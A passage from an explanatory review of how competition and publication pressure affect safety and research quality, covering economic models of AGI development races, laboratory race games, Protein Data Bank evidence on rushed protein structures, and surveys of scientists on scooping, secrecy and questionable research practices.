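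In a later model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), more firms do make things worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

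The two results rest on different assumptions about what competitors give up for safety. In Polborn's earlier model, a restriction only weakens a player in the contest, and every player has a product to compete with. In the later one, safety uses up staff and equipment that a firm with a small budget badly needs for speed. Giving each firm more resources therefore makes a catastrophe less likely when there are few firms, but more likely when there are many. Breaking up large developers, or merging small ones, could help or harm depending on which sacrifice matters more.

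### When competition does no harm

In the two-team model, competition causes no danger if the leader's advantage is at least as large as the enmity. With capabilities between 0 and 2 and an enmity of 0.2, this happens in 81 per cent of races. Stafford and colleagues find that when enmity is low enough, neither state deploys the technology until it has fully mastered it. But in their model, a clear leader does not always make a race safer. When enmity is high and the trailing state is capable enough to have a chance of winning, it may risk deploying a technology it barely understands, and it would be more careful if it caught up.

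*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the threat of a disaster, however terrible, doesn't frighten everyone into restraint. If a catastrophe would hit a player just as hard whoever caused it, and waiting doesn't protect the player from a rival's mistakes, then the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice between moving first and moving second.

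In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and both firms are at risk only when the more advanced one gets ahead of it. The leader can therefore lower the risk for both by pausing. Suppose profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms raced and by 5 per cent if both kept to the safe pace. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster above about 5 per cent a year, the safe pace is more profitable for both.

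Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low. When the risk is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain, but if the risk rises in proportion to the firms' lead over safety knowledge, faster progress never eliminates the racing equilibrium. A firm that expects its rival to race regardless would lose profit by pausing, and the rival would still keep the danger high.

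Competition can also make firms release products too late. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release an AI product now or test it privately and release it later. Releasing a product reveals whether it is safe, and if the products are similar, the rival learns something about its own. Each firm may then wait for the other to go first, even when both would earn more by releasing together. A race to release too early is more likely when being first brings a lasting advantage. It is also more likely when the products are similar. If one firm's product turns out to be safe, its rival's probably is too, so the rival is likely to stay in the market, which makes an early start more valuable.

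### Too little precaution without a rival

A firm or laboratory with no competitors still has reason to take too few precautions if other people bear most of the harm. Choi and colleagues start with a single firm. If its product is safe, the firm earns a profit of 1 and consumers gain an additional benefit, C. If the product is unsafe, it does total harm D, but the firm pays only L in liability. The firm is too willing to release the product when D/L is greater than 1 + C, which means that it bears a smaller share of the harm than it receives of the benefit.

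Let C be 1, D be 20 and L be 4, and suppose the firm can only release the product untested or abandon it. The firm expects to profit from a release if the chance that the product is unsafe is below one in five, but society expects to gain only if that chance is below one in 11. Between these limits, the firm releases the product even though the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit, and it does so without pressure from a rival. Raising its liability to 10 would make the two limits equal. If consumers stood to gain much more than the firm, however, the same liability could make it too cautious.

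The same reasoning applies to a scientist working alone on a dangerous pathogen, who would receive all the credit for a discovery but bear only part of the harm from an escape. Sharing credit more evenly between winners and runners-up would not correct this imbalance.

Gan tried to separate two causes of haste, the contest itself and each company's counting only its own share of the danger. Removing the contest first closed more than nine-tenths of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common limit. Removing it second closed less, and the contest's average share over both orders is 65 per cent. That average falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75. The common limit serves only the companies' joint interests, because Gan leaves out losses to everyone else. A company that ignored those losses would have reason to go too fast even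 without competitors.

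## Experiments that put people in competition

Experiments can show, at least on a small scale, whether people rush when they face a rival. The researcher decides who faces a rival, so people who enjoy racing can't choose the competitive group, and a difference between the groups probably comes from the competition.

### Guessing before a rival does

*Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019) uses a computer game to model the choice between publishing now and collecting more data. Each player sees a grid of 25 black tiles and has to guess whether more of them are yellow or blue underneath. The player can click at most one tile a second to reveal its colour. The player may guess at any time and then moves on to the next grid. A correct guess earns 15 cents and a wrong one costs 15 cents.

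Players without a rival had 20 minutes to work through as many grids as they could, so they also had some reason to hurry. Each player in the competitive version played against the recorded guesses of one of these earlier players. If the recorded guess was correct and came sooner, the competing player neither won nor lost anything on that grid.

This rule rewards haste. Against a rival who is right 80 per cent of the time, a player who guesses first and is right 75 per cent of the time earns an average of half a point per grid (0.75 − 0.25). A player who guesses after the rival and is right 85 per cent of the time can score only on the grids that the rival got wrong, and earns an average of 0.14 of a point per grid (0.2 × (0.85 − 0.15)).

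The 260 players were all students at Arizona State University. Those with a rival turned over 3.7 fewer tiles before guessing and were 7 percentage points less likely to be right. A journal had accepted the design and the planned analysis before Tiokhin and Derex collected the data, so they couldn't have searched for a favourable result afterwards. They measured the quality of the answers, and nobody's safety was at stake.

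Half of the players had to solve an arithmetic problem before each click. Those with a rival could have won by solving the problems faster, with no loss of accuracy. Tiokhin and Derex expected them to do so because earlier experiments had found that competition makes people work harder. But they solved the problems no faster than players without a rival. Instead they guessed earlier, turning over 3.1 fewer tiles, and their accuracy was again 7 points lower. Tiokhin and Derex suggest that guessing early was the less tiring way to win. A student in a short game also has fewer ways to work harder than a laboratory does, so this is only weak evidence that competition doesn't make scientists work harder.

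*Decisions from experience* reports a similar result from a different game, in which 277 people drew samples to learn about their options before choosing one. People searching alone drew about 14 samples, while those in competition drew about four. Competitors cut their search this much whether the samples made the better option easy or hard to identify, and they made worse choices overall.

Searching so little may still make sense for the individual, because a player who keeps looking may lose the chance to choose. Tiokhin and Derex likewise found no sign that players with a rival earned less money per minute, though they answered a smaller share of questions correctly. In science, much of the harm from wrong answers would fall on the people who rely on them.

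Scientists might be more or less tempted to rush than these players. A wrong guess in the tile game lost as much as a right one earned, whereas a scientist who publishes a false finding may never be penalized for it. But scientists can also switch to a less crowded problem, and they often need their earlier results to be right to solve the next problem, while each grid in the game was independent of the last.

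### What scientists say they would skip

To test the predictions of their race model, Hill and Stein sent a survey to just over 3,000 structural biologists, 309 of whom completed it. Respondents imagined that they had preliminary results for a project, and Hill and Stein varied the details at random.

Some participants read that the project would probably appear in a leading journal such as *Science* or *Nature*, and others read that it would appear in a medium-impact journal in their field. The first group put the chance that another team was working on something very similar at 72 per cent, and the second group put it at 57 per cent.

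In a separate question, respondents were told either that a rival was very unlikely (less than a 10 per cent chance) or that one was very likely (more than 90 per cent). They said they would take 17 months to finish and submit the paper if a rival was unlikely, and 11 months if one was likely.

They also said which of six checks they would carry out first: repeating the key experiments, running additional ones, and reviewing the code, the analysis, the literature and the manuscript. Hill and Stein gave one point for "yes" and half a point for "maybe", and averaged the scores into an index of quality. The likely rival lowered the index by 3.4 per cent, and lowered the scores for repeating the key experiments and running additional ones by between 5 and 10 per cent.

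So respondents would cut about a third of the time but hardly any of the checks. A 3.4 per cent fall is equivalent to at most about one respondent in five dropping a single check. Respondents may have meant to work longer hours or put other projects aside instead. They may also have been reluctant to admit, even anonymously, that they would skip a check. The answers were also coarse, since a scientist who would repeat an experiment once instead of three times could still truthfully answer "yes".

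The survey also compared being almost certain that a rival existed with being almost certain that none did. The structural biologists' own estimates of the chance of a rival differed by only 15 percentage points between important and ordinary projects. If working time falls steadily as a rival becomes more likely, a difference of that size would shorten a project by about one month, not six.

Hill and Stein then extended the survey to nine other fields, including ecology, immunology, optics and social psychology. They contacted nearly 100,000 researchers and received 8,237 complete responses. Competition reduced intended working time in every field. Because they sampled structural biologists in two ways, they had 11 estimates of competition's effect on the quality index, and ten were negative. Structural biologists stood out mainly in how strongly they expected important projects to attract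 rivals.

Fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted took part, and those who did only described what they would do. None of the six checks was a safety precaution.

### Forty-five experiments on one question

Competitors may also cheat. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues had 45 research teams each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They then ran all the designs with a total of 18,123 randomly assigned participants.

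In one design, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, earning 10 pence for each answer they claimed. Those in competition earned another 70 pence if they reported a higher score than someone else. A second design tested whether competing makes people less generous afterwards. Participants in the competitive group tried to win £10 by positioning sliders on a screen, and everyone then decided how much of a separate 50 pence to give to charity. The first design is closer to scientific misconduct, because lying helps a participant win.

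Across all the designs, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.085 standard deviations, a very small effect. If behaviour in each group follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if competition had no effect.

The results also varied far more from design to design than chance would explain. The true effects had a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.19, about twice the average effect. If they follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs in ten. Huber and colleagues couldn't explain most of this variation. The effect of competition didn't clearly depend on whether bad behaviour helped a participant win, although 45 designs are too few to rule out a modest difference.

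A researcher who had run only one of these experiments could have reached a confident but misleading conclusion. The same caution applies to the tile game, although a similar result from a second search game gives it some support.

### Deadlines, layoffs and safety rules

Experiments on safety precautions are harder to find, and the two described here used a deadline or a threat to people's jobs instead of a rival.

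In a master's dissertation in ergonomics, *Effect of Time Pressure in Behavioural Compliance with Warnings*, Meireles (2015) asked 50 people to carry out a routine safety inspection in a virtual building. Some signs warned of hazards and explained how to avoid them, while others identified safety devices such as a gas valve. During the inspection a fire broke out, and the participants had to follow exit signs to escape. Those under time pressure complied less with the signs.

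This is schedule pressure, and it affected something close to a physical precaution, but the fire could not burn anyone. Hurried people may also have missed the signs rather than chosen to ignore them. Missing a warning may lead to the same injury as ignoring it, but a researcher who misses one isn't knowingly taking a risk.

Workers who feel insecure in their jobs tend to have worse safety records, but a poor safety record could also put someone's job at risk. To test whether insecurity makes people less safe, the psychologist Tahira Probst threatened some participants in a laboratory experiment with layoffs. They broke more safety rules than the other participants and produced lower-quality work (Probst, 2004).

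Probst's experiment is unusual in measuring both quality and safety, and both got worse. The threat of a layoff is more like a researcher's expiring contract than a race between two laboratories, so the result is more relevant to publication pressure than to priority races. Even that comparison is loose, because the participants were not scientists competing on their publications.

### An AI race with a £2 prize

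In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate payment. The race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won £2, and tied players split the prize.

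A winner who has made unsafe choices may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk rises in proportion to the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum that Fernández Domingos and Han set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The table compares expected earnings in a nine-round race, the average length under these rules, with the choices made by the 338 players in the main analysis from the second round on.

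| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe choice against an always-safe rival | Share of choices that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.18 | £1.22 | £2.18 | 64% |
| 60% | £1.18 | £0.54 | £2.06 | 56% |
| 90% | £1.18 | £0.14 | £1.99 | 56% |

A single unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe. Even in the most dangerous version, that choice carries a risk of only 10 per cent in a nine-round race, or 18 per cent if the race ends after five rounds. But if both players always choose unsafely in that version, they can expect to lose nearly everything.

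Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, but they found no difference. Players in the 10 per cent version, which was added later, made more unsafe choices, but 69 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version. When the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Players' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate test, did not predict how they played the race.

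Players seemed to respond to each other. In one analysis, players who had just played safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to unsafe if their rival had just played unsafe. In the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, which accounted for some pairs being more reckless overall than others, the odds were only about a third higher, and the difference was not quite statistically significant.

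The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. In a simple analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development. Only a more detailed analysis linked being ahead to safer play, mainly after rounds in which both players had chosen safe development. The link was barely significant in one version of that analysis and not significant in another.

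Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have taken fewer risks alone. The setback hit only the player who had made the unsafe choices, whereas in the models of dangerous races a disaster ruins the loser too.

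## What publication records show about rushed work

Games and questionnaires can't show whether scientists publish worse research when they race. That requires knowing how long each team worked, whether it had a rival, and how good its result was, regardless of how interesting others found it. Structural biology is one of the few fields that keep such records. They provide unusually direct evidence of how haste affects the quality of real research, but they don't measure its safety.

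### Why protein structures make a good test

Biologists usually work out a protein's shape by X-ray crystallography. They crystallize the protein from solution, which takes patience and luck, then fire X-rays at the crystals and record how the rays scatter. They build a model of the molecule from this pattern and adjust it until the pattern it would produce is close enough to the recorded one. A team in a hurry can settle for a mediocre crystal or stop adjusting the model early.

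Hill and Stein tested the predictions of their race model on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. The archive opened in 1971 with seven structures and held nearly 150,000 by 2018. Since the late 1990s, most journals and funders have required biologists to upload their structures to it. Most projects in the archive address the same question with the same method, so they are easy to compare. Most entries also give the dates on which the team X-rayed its crystals and uploaded the finished structure. The time between these dates doesn't include growing the crystals, so the results on working time are less certain than those on quality.

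Software scores every structure the same way, and authors can't manipulate the scores. Hill and Stein combined three of them into a quality index. Resolution is the finest detail in the X-ray data, measured in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), so a lower figure is better. Below 1.5 ångströms individual atoms are distinct, and above 4 their positions are meaningless. The team sets aside a tenth of the data while building the model, and R-free measures how badly the model fits that tenth. The last score counts places where the model bends the protein's chain at unrealistic angles.

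Hill and Stein also needed a measure of how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. They predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure's paper, using facts available at the start, such as the organism the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction is rough, explaining only about 18 per cent of the variation in citation rankings.

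### Important proteins get worse structures

Hill and Stein kept only the first structure of each protein, since later teams had no chance of being first. Among structures from ordinary university and company laboratories, they compared proteins at the 90th percentile of expected importance with proteins at the 10th. The more important proteins were 4 percentage points more likely to be in a priority race, an increase of about 60 per cent. Laboratories typically took 22 months to finish a structure, but finished those of the more important proteins over two months sooner. Those structures also scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a quarter of them would score above the average for the less important proteins.

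A rough structure is often enough to understand what a protein does, but designing a drug to fit it takes a resolution of about 2.5 ångströms or better. About 35 per cent of the first structures from ordinary laboratories are not that sharp. A worsening of 0.7 standard deviations, about a third of an ångström, would take an average structure from 2.2 ångströms to roughly the 2.5 limit.

When Hill and Stein compared projects under the same lead researcher, the important ones still scored about 0.5 standard deviations lower, which suggests that the gap is not just due to careless laboratories preferring famous proteins. The difference in working time, however, was no longer statistically significant. The pattern also held among papers in the same journal, so it is probably not explained by leading general journals having reviewers who are worse at judging structures.

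It is harder to rule out that important proteins are more difficult to solve. Larger molecules are harder to crystallize and model, and accounting for size raised the share of the variation in quality that Hill and Stein could explain from 7 to 21 per cent. But it narrowed the gap in quality between important and unimportant proteins by only about a tenth. Size therefore can't explain most of the gap, though important proteins may be more difficult for other reasons.

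### Laboratories with less reason to race

Important proteins might be harder to solve in ways the data don't show. To account for this, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aimed to cover the whole range of protein shapes and cared less about winning credit for particular ones. If important proteins are harder to solve, they should be harder for these groups too.

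| | Ordinary laboratories | Structural-genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Structures with a published paper | 83% | 19% |
| Structures in a priority race | 8% | 3% |
| Working time on important proteins, compared with unimportant ones | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer |
| Quality of important proteins' structures, compared with unimportant ones | 0.7 standard deviations lower | 0.3 standard deviations lower |

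The quality gap is 0.4 standard deviations larger in ordinary laboratories than in the groups, and Hill and Stein attribute this difference to competition. They consider this estimate conservative because the groups published a fifth of their structures and may have cared somewhat about priority. But the groups spent longer on important proteins, which suggests that these proteins are harder and that the full gap of 0.7 overstates the effect of racing.

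The groups were under less pressure to publish in general, so the comparison might have reflected publication pressure instead of racing. But ordinary laboratories needed papers even from their work on unimportant proteins, and on those proteins the two kinds of team produced structures of about the same quality. Quality differed only on proteins where rivals were more likely.

The evidence is weakest for the races that Hill and Stein could observe directly. Teams in these races finished about five months sooner than other teams, but their structures scored only 0.02 standard deviations lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hill and Stein attribute the small difference to their measure of competition, which counts a team as having no rival if the rival it feared never appeared.

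To get around this problem, they compared human proteins, which attract more races because of their medical uses, with proteins from other species. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. They estimate that this much extra competition shortened the work by about two months and lowered quality by 0.2 standard deviations. Scaled up, the estimate implies that going from no chance of a race to a certain one would lower quality by 7 standard deviations, which is hard to believe. Either the recorded races are a small part of the competition that scientists fear, or the work on human proteins is of lower quality for other reasons as well. The first explanation has some support, because structural biologists in the survey experiment put the chance of a rival at well over half, while the archive shows a race for only 8 per cent of structures.

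### The price of repair

Other teams often return to a rushed structure. Hill and Stein looked for later, better structures of each protein and found that these closed about 75 per cent of the quality gap they attribute to competition. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and the best version took 4.1 years.

Improving a rushed structure takes a lot of work because the second team usually has to start again with a new crystal. Suppose a team could reach 2.5 ångströms in a year but stops after six months at 3.0. Another team that wants the better structure must then spend a full year on it, so the two teams spend a year and a half in total. Haste does less damage where others can build on unfinished work. If a naturalist rushes out a survey of 350 bird species instead of 700, someone else can add the other 350 without redoing the first 350.

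Replicating a structure costs roughly $120,000. At that price, Hill and Stein estimate that repairs since 1971 have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion, depending on which later structures count as repairs. Other plausible prices widen the range to $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

The upper figures include repeated structures that were no better than the originals, so they are probably much too high. Even the lower figures assume that nobody would have needed to improve on a careful first attempt, though better instruments would have prompted some teams to try again. But none of the figures accounts for the years spent waiting for a structure good enough to design a drug. In an interview for Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025), Hill said that society is probably happy,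 in some ways, to pay for the repairs, but could also change the incentives so that it wouldn't have to.

### What losing a race costs

In the race model, teams rush more when the runner-up's share is smaller. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the same archive to measure that share. The archive keeps each uploaded structure hidden until the paper comes out, or for a year if no paper appears. They counted a race whenever two teams had uploaded the same or a very similar protein before either structure became public. The losing team therefore hadn't seen the winner's structure, and its own structure appears in the archive even if the team gave up on publishing. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of projects.

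In one of these races, a team at Leiden University X-rayed its crystals of an enzyme complex in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team uploaded its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before the Leiden team, and the Leiden structure became public two months after Irvine's. The Irvine team's paper in *Science* received 52 citations in five years, while the Leiden team's paper in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* received 39.

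Winning teams came somewhat more often from leading universities, but adjusting for such differences hardly changed the results. Winners' and losers' structures were about equally good, so extra care doesn't explain why the losers finished second. This fits the race model, in which both teams hurry.

Scooped papers received 21 per cent fewer citations over five years, so the losing paper got 44 per cent of the pair's total. Scooped teams were 20 per cent less likely to publish in one of the top ten journals, but only 2.6 percentage points less likely to publish at all. Most of the lost citations came from publication in a less prominent journal. When both papers appeared in ranked journals, the gap was 16 per cent, and it fell to 4 per cent once Hill and Stein controlled for the journal. Runners-up whose structures came out within a month of the winner's lost no citations, while those eight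 months behind lost about half.

Losing a race can also affect a scientist's later career. Papers that scooped scientists published over the next five years received 20 per cent fewer citations than the winners' later papers. The gap was 34 per cent for newcomers, whose first paper had appeared no more than seven years before the race. Newcomers who lost were 12 per cent less likely to publish anything else in the life and medical sciences during those five years. A team's reputation could matter more than whether it finished first. When a little-known laboratory beat a prominent one, the little-known laboratory received only 46 per cent of the pair's citations.

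Scientists expect losing a race to be much worse than the archive's figures suggest. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just completed a very promising project. The 822 who replied estimated their chance of getting scooped before publication and what would happen if a rival published the same result in *Science*. The table compares their average answers with the archive's figures, both overall and for the races most like the imagined one.

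| | Scientists' estimate | All projects | Most similar projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting scooped | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after getting scooped | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Scientists may be this pessimistic partly because they define getting scooped more broadly than the archive's figures do. The figures cover only cases in which two teams had finished nearly identical structures, but a scientist may also count a rival who publishes a related finding or makes a half-finished project pointless. Only 9 per cent of the scientists contacted replied, and they may have been the more worried ones. But if their answers are typical, many teams rush to avoid a penalty they believe is nearly three times its real size.

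Scientists who know a rival has beaten them tend to take longer over their own paper. Hill and Stein also studied teams that had collected their X-ray data but not uploaded a structure when a rival's came out. These teams took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that were scooped after uploading. They also put more proteins into their papers and wrote more about what the proteins do. Part of the delay arose because they had more left to do, and teams that gave up at this stage don't appear in the data. Still, the extra work suggests that once teams can't be first, they would rather publish a fuller paper late than a thin one quickly.

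### Retractions, bias and cash bonuses

Publication pressure might lead to bias or fraud as well as haste. The 2012 Scientific American column on competition cited a steep rise in retractions. According to *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage* (Fanelli, Costas and Larivière, 2015), the rise is entirely due to more journals starting to retract papers and isn't a sign that misconduct has increased.

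Fanelli and colleagues tested whether pressure to publish predicts retractions. They took 611 papers retracted in 2010 and 2011, usually for misconduct, and compared their authors with those of neighbouring papers in the same issues to control for differences between journals and fields. They did the same for 2,226 corrected papers. They treated corrections as a sign of integrity, because scientists aren't punished for leaving a small mistake uncorrected.

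Scientists with many papers and citations had fewer retractions, although they would be expected to have more if the pressure to publish drives misconduct. Those with more citations also corrected their papers more often. Retractions were no more likely in countries that tie careers or university funding to publications.

This is good evidence against the idea that the most productive scientists are the most dishonest, but it is weaker evidence about pressure, because a scientist with few papers and an expiring contract may feel more desperate than one with many papers. Fanelli and colleagues also found more retractions among scientists early in their careers. They mention two possible reasons, that young researchers haven't yet absorbed the norms of science and that they have more to gain and less to lose from fraud. The second is close to what people usually mean by publication pressure.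 The counts of papers and citations also continued to 2012 and 2013, so exposure may have lowered the totals of some authors with retractions.

Cash bonuses for publishing are a more direct incentive. Fanelli and colleagues compared other countries with China, South Korea and Turkey, which they classed as paying such bonuses to individual scientists. They ran two main versions of the analysis, which differed in whether they examined a paper's first or last author when none of its authors had more than one retraction. Retractions were significantly more likely in the bonus-paying countries only in the last-author version. Even that result may have another cause, because these countries differ from the others in many ways besides bonuses.

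An earlier study, Fanelli's *Do Pressures to Publish Increase Scientists' Bias?* (2010), found signs that pressure does matter. Fanelli took a large sample of US papers and recorded whether each supported the hypothesis it tested. Papers from states that produced more academic papers per person were more likely to report positive results, and the difference grew when Fanelli adjusted for research spending and the type of study. Fanelli had predicted this, reasoning that journals prefer positive results and so scientists under pressure have more reason to find them. But scientists in productive states might also choose better hypotheses, or leave more of their negative results unpublished without distorting the rest. A state's output per person is also a very indirect measure of the pressure on any one author.

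The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Pressure could lead many scientists to shade their results a little without leading more of them to commit fraud. Most of that shading would not lead to retractions, and neither would most honest but hasty work. A structure at 3 ångströms, for example, is a poor guide for designing a drug, but a journal has no reason to retract it.

### Harm that the records leave out

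*Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications* cites studies suggesting that fraud has put hundreds of thousands of patients at risk, because they took part in fraudulent research or received treatment based on it. The paper also describes the causes of misconduct as varied and poorly understood, so these figures can't show how much of the risk came from pressure to publish.

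Another laboratory can replace a poor protein structure with a better one, but neither the Protein Data Bank nor retraction notices record laboratory accidents, such as a technician getting hurt while preparing the crystals. A team that skipped safety training to win a race would therefore look the same in these records as one that rushed only its structural model.

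## What scientists report about pressure, conduct and safety

Researchers can use surveys to ask scientists why they hurried and whether anyone got hurt, and surveys cover many more fields than the protein archive. But the answers depend on what scientists notice, remember and are willing to admit.

### Getting scooped and keeping quiet

In 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed scientists at American universities. Of those contacted, 89 per cent replied, and few later surveys have come close to that rate. Hagstrom reported in *Competition in Science* (1974) that more than 60 per cent had lost a race to publish a discovery at least once. About a third worried about losing one in their current work, and the worry was more common among those who were young or had lost before.

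A career total this high can arise even when each project has a low risk of being scooped. Hill and Stein found that about 3 per cent of projects in the protein archive lost a race. At that rate, a scientist who completed 30 projects would have a 60 per cent chance of losing at least one race.

Hagstrom also found that competition led some scientists to move to another specialty and made others secretive. In *For Money or Glory?* (2008), Hong and Walsh compared answers to Hagstrom's survey in three fields with those from a similar survey in 1998. The table gives the share of scientists who were at least slightly concerned about getting scooped, and the share who didn't feel safe discussing their current research with everyone doing similar work.

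| Field | Concerned, 1966 | Concerned, 1998 | Secretive, 1966 | Secretive, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental biology | 63% | 81% | 55% | 87% |
| Mathematics | 60% | 68% | 45% | 55% |
| Physics | 68% | 67% | 48% | 64% |
| All three | 64% | 74% | 49% | 72% |

Biologists made up more of the later sample, but the final figure would still be about 69 per cent with the 1966 mix of fields. However, the later survey had only about 200 usable responses from these fields and drew its names from professional society directories, so part of the change may reflect who answered.

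In the 1998 answers, concern about getting scooped was the strongest predictor of secrecy. Each step up a four-point scale of concern roughly doubled the odds of a more secretive answer. Scientists with company funding also tended to be more secretive, while those with company collaborators tended to be less so. Growing competition can't fully explain the rise in secrecy, because physicists became more secretive without becoming more worried about rivals.

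Secrecy can harm the quality of research by making errors harder to find. Hong and Walsh cite an earlier survey of life scientists in which 28 per cent said that other researchers' secrecy had prevented them from verifying published work.

### What scientists say they do to stay ahead

Anderson, Ronning and colleagues (2007), in *The Perverse Effects of Competition on Scientists' Work and Relationships*, analysed discussions among 51 biomedical, clinical, biological and behavioural scientists at major American research universities. The scientists met in 2002 in six groups, three of associate professors and three of more junior scientists. The moderators asked about work, ethics and careers but not about competition. Participants kept bringing it up anyway, and none mentioned a good effect on their own work.

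One junior scientist presented a paper on how nurses make ethical decisions, and several well-known nurse-ethicists asked for a copy. Colleagues said only a fool would send an unpublished manuscript, so the scientist didn't share it. Other scientists described leaving "tiny little details" out of their published methods so that rivals couldn't catch up. Anderson and colleagues class leaving out these details as sabotage, because nobody can repeat or build on an experiment without the full method.

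Competition also affected how scientists treated rivals' papers. One participant recalled a supervisor who agreed to review a competitor's manuscript and then delayed the review while the supervisor's own laboratory did similar experiments. The participant and a colleague stalled their own work to avoid an unfair advantage, and the competitor got the credit.

Some participants described careless work. One said a scientist might not repeat an experiment with another set of controls because that would take three more months, and a bigger laboratory might publish in the meantime, "and you get nothing". This is almost exactly the choice in the race models. Another scientist faced publication pressure with no rival involved. The head of department wanted more publications that year, so the scientist published a result that had appeared three times in one week but not the next.

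These accounts show that scientists recognise the trade-off between speed and care, but they don't show how often scientists choose speed. Some of the stories were second-hand, and one complaint in a group discussion can easily prompt another. Anderson and colleagues sorted the effects of competition into six themes. None concerned physical safety, but the moderators had not set out to discuss it.

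### Publication pressure and questionable practices

In *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022) tried to survey every academic researcher in the Netherlands to measure how common such conduct is. They sent 63,778 invitations and received 6,813 complete responses. They could calculate a reliable response rate only for the eight institutions that supported the survey, where it was 21.2 per cent.

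Respondents rated how often they had engaged in 11 questionable research practices over the previous three years, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). These practices fall short of fraud but can make research less reliable. About 51 per cent rated at least one practice 5 or higher. The most common practices were leaving valid negative results unpublished (17.5 per cent) and saying too little about a study's flaws (17 per cent).

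Researchers who felt more publication pressure reported more of these practices. A one-standard-deviation increase in pressure raised the odds of frequently engaging in at least one by 22 per cent. This would raise the average chance of 51 per cent to about 56 per cent.

Gopalakrishna and colleagues also asked how competitive each respondent's field was, which is closer to asking about rivals. Competitiveness had no statistically significant link with frequent questionable practices. But they analysed it together with publication pressure, so if competition leads to bad practice by making researchers feel pressed to publish, that would appear as an effect of publication pressure. Scholars in the arts and humanities reported the most competition and the most publication pressure, yet the fewest frequent questionable practices, partly because many of the listed practices didn't apply to their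 work.

Later surveys have also found a modest link between publication pressure and questionable research practices. Brooker (2026), in *Why researchers cut corners*, analysed responses from 3,050 researchers, most of them in Europe. All had volunteered for further research after an earlier survey, and the response rate among these volunteers was only 19.3 per cent. Researchers who reported one standard deviation more publication pressure scored, on average, 0.12 standard deviations higher on questionable practices. Pressure to win funding was not significantly linked to these practices.

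Wanting fame, esteem or influence was linked to questionable practices about as strongly as publication pressure was, while wanting to advance one's career had no clear direct link. This fits Merton's view that scientists want recognition for its own sake, but people who admit to wanting fame may also be more willing to admit to bad conduct.

The same problem affects the findings on pressure, because each respondent reported both the pressure and the conduct. In an invented example, half of all researchers feel pressure and half cut corners, but the two are unrelated. Half of the respondents answer both questions frankly, while the rest say no half the time when the true answer is yes. Among those who reported pressure, 42 per cent would admit to cutting corners, compared with 35 per cent of the others. Differences in frankness alone produce that gap, which is about as large as the one in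 the Dutch survey.

Researchers may also blame pressure for things they would have done anyway, or feel more pressure because their work is going badly. Both surveys took place at a single point in time, so neither can show whether the pressure or the problems came first. Low response rates add to the uncertainty, because researchers under pressure might be keen to complain about it or too busy to reply.

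Gopalakrishna and colleagues asked about fraud using a method in which chance partly determines each answer, so a "yes" doesn't reveal whether that person cheated. They estimated that 8.3 per cent of researchers had fabricated or falsified research in the previous three years. Publication pressure had no statistically significant link with fraud, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a link as strong as the one with questionable practices.

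Surveys of research integrity seldom cover conduct that could injure someone. The closest of the 11 practices in the Dutch survey is paying too little attention to equipment, skills or expertise, which 14.7 per cent of respondents reported doing frequently. But this could mean using a badly calibrated instrument or a dangerous one. *The ‘shades of grey’ in research integrity*, published in 2026, describes a survey about 12 practices, including carrying out research without ethical approval. Getting approval is closer to a safety precaution because ethics committees are meant to protect study participants, although researchers also need it for many studies that pose little physical risk.

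### Injuries and obstacles to safe work

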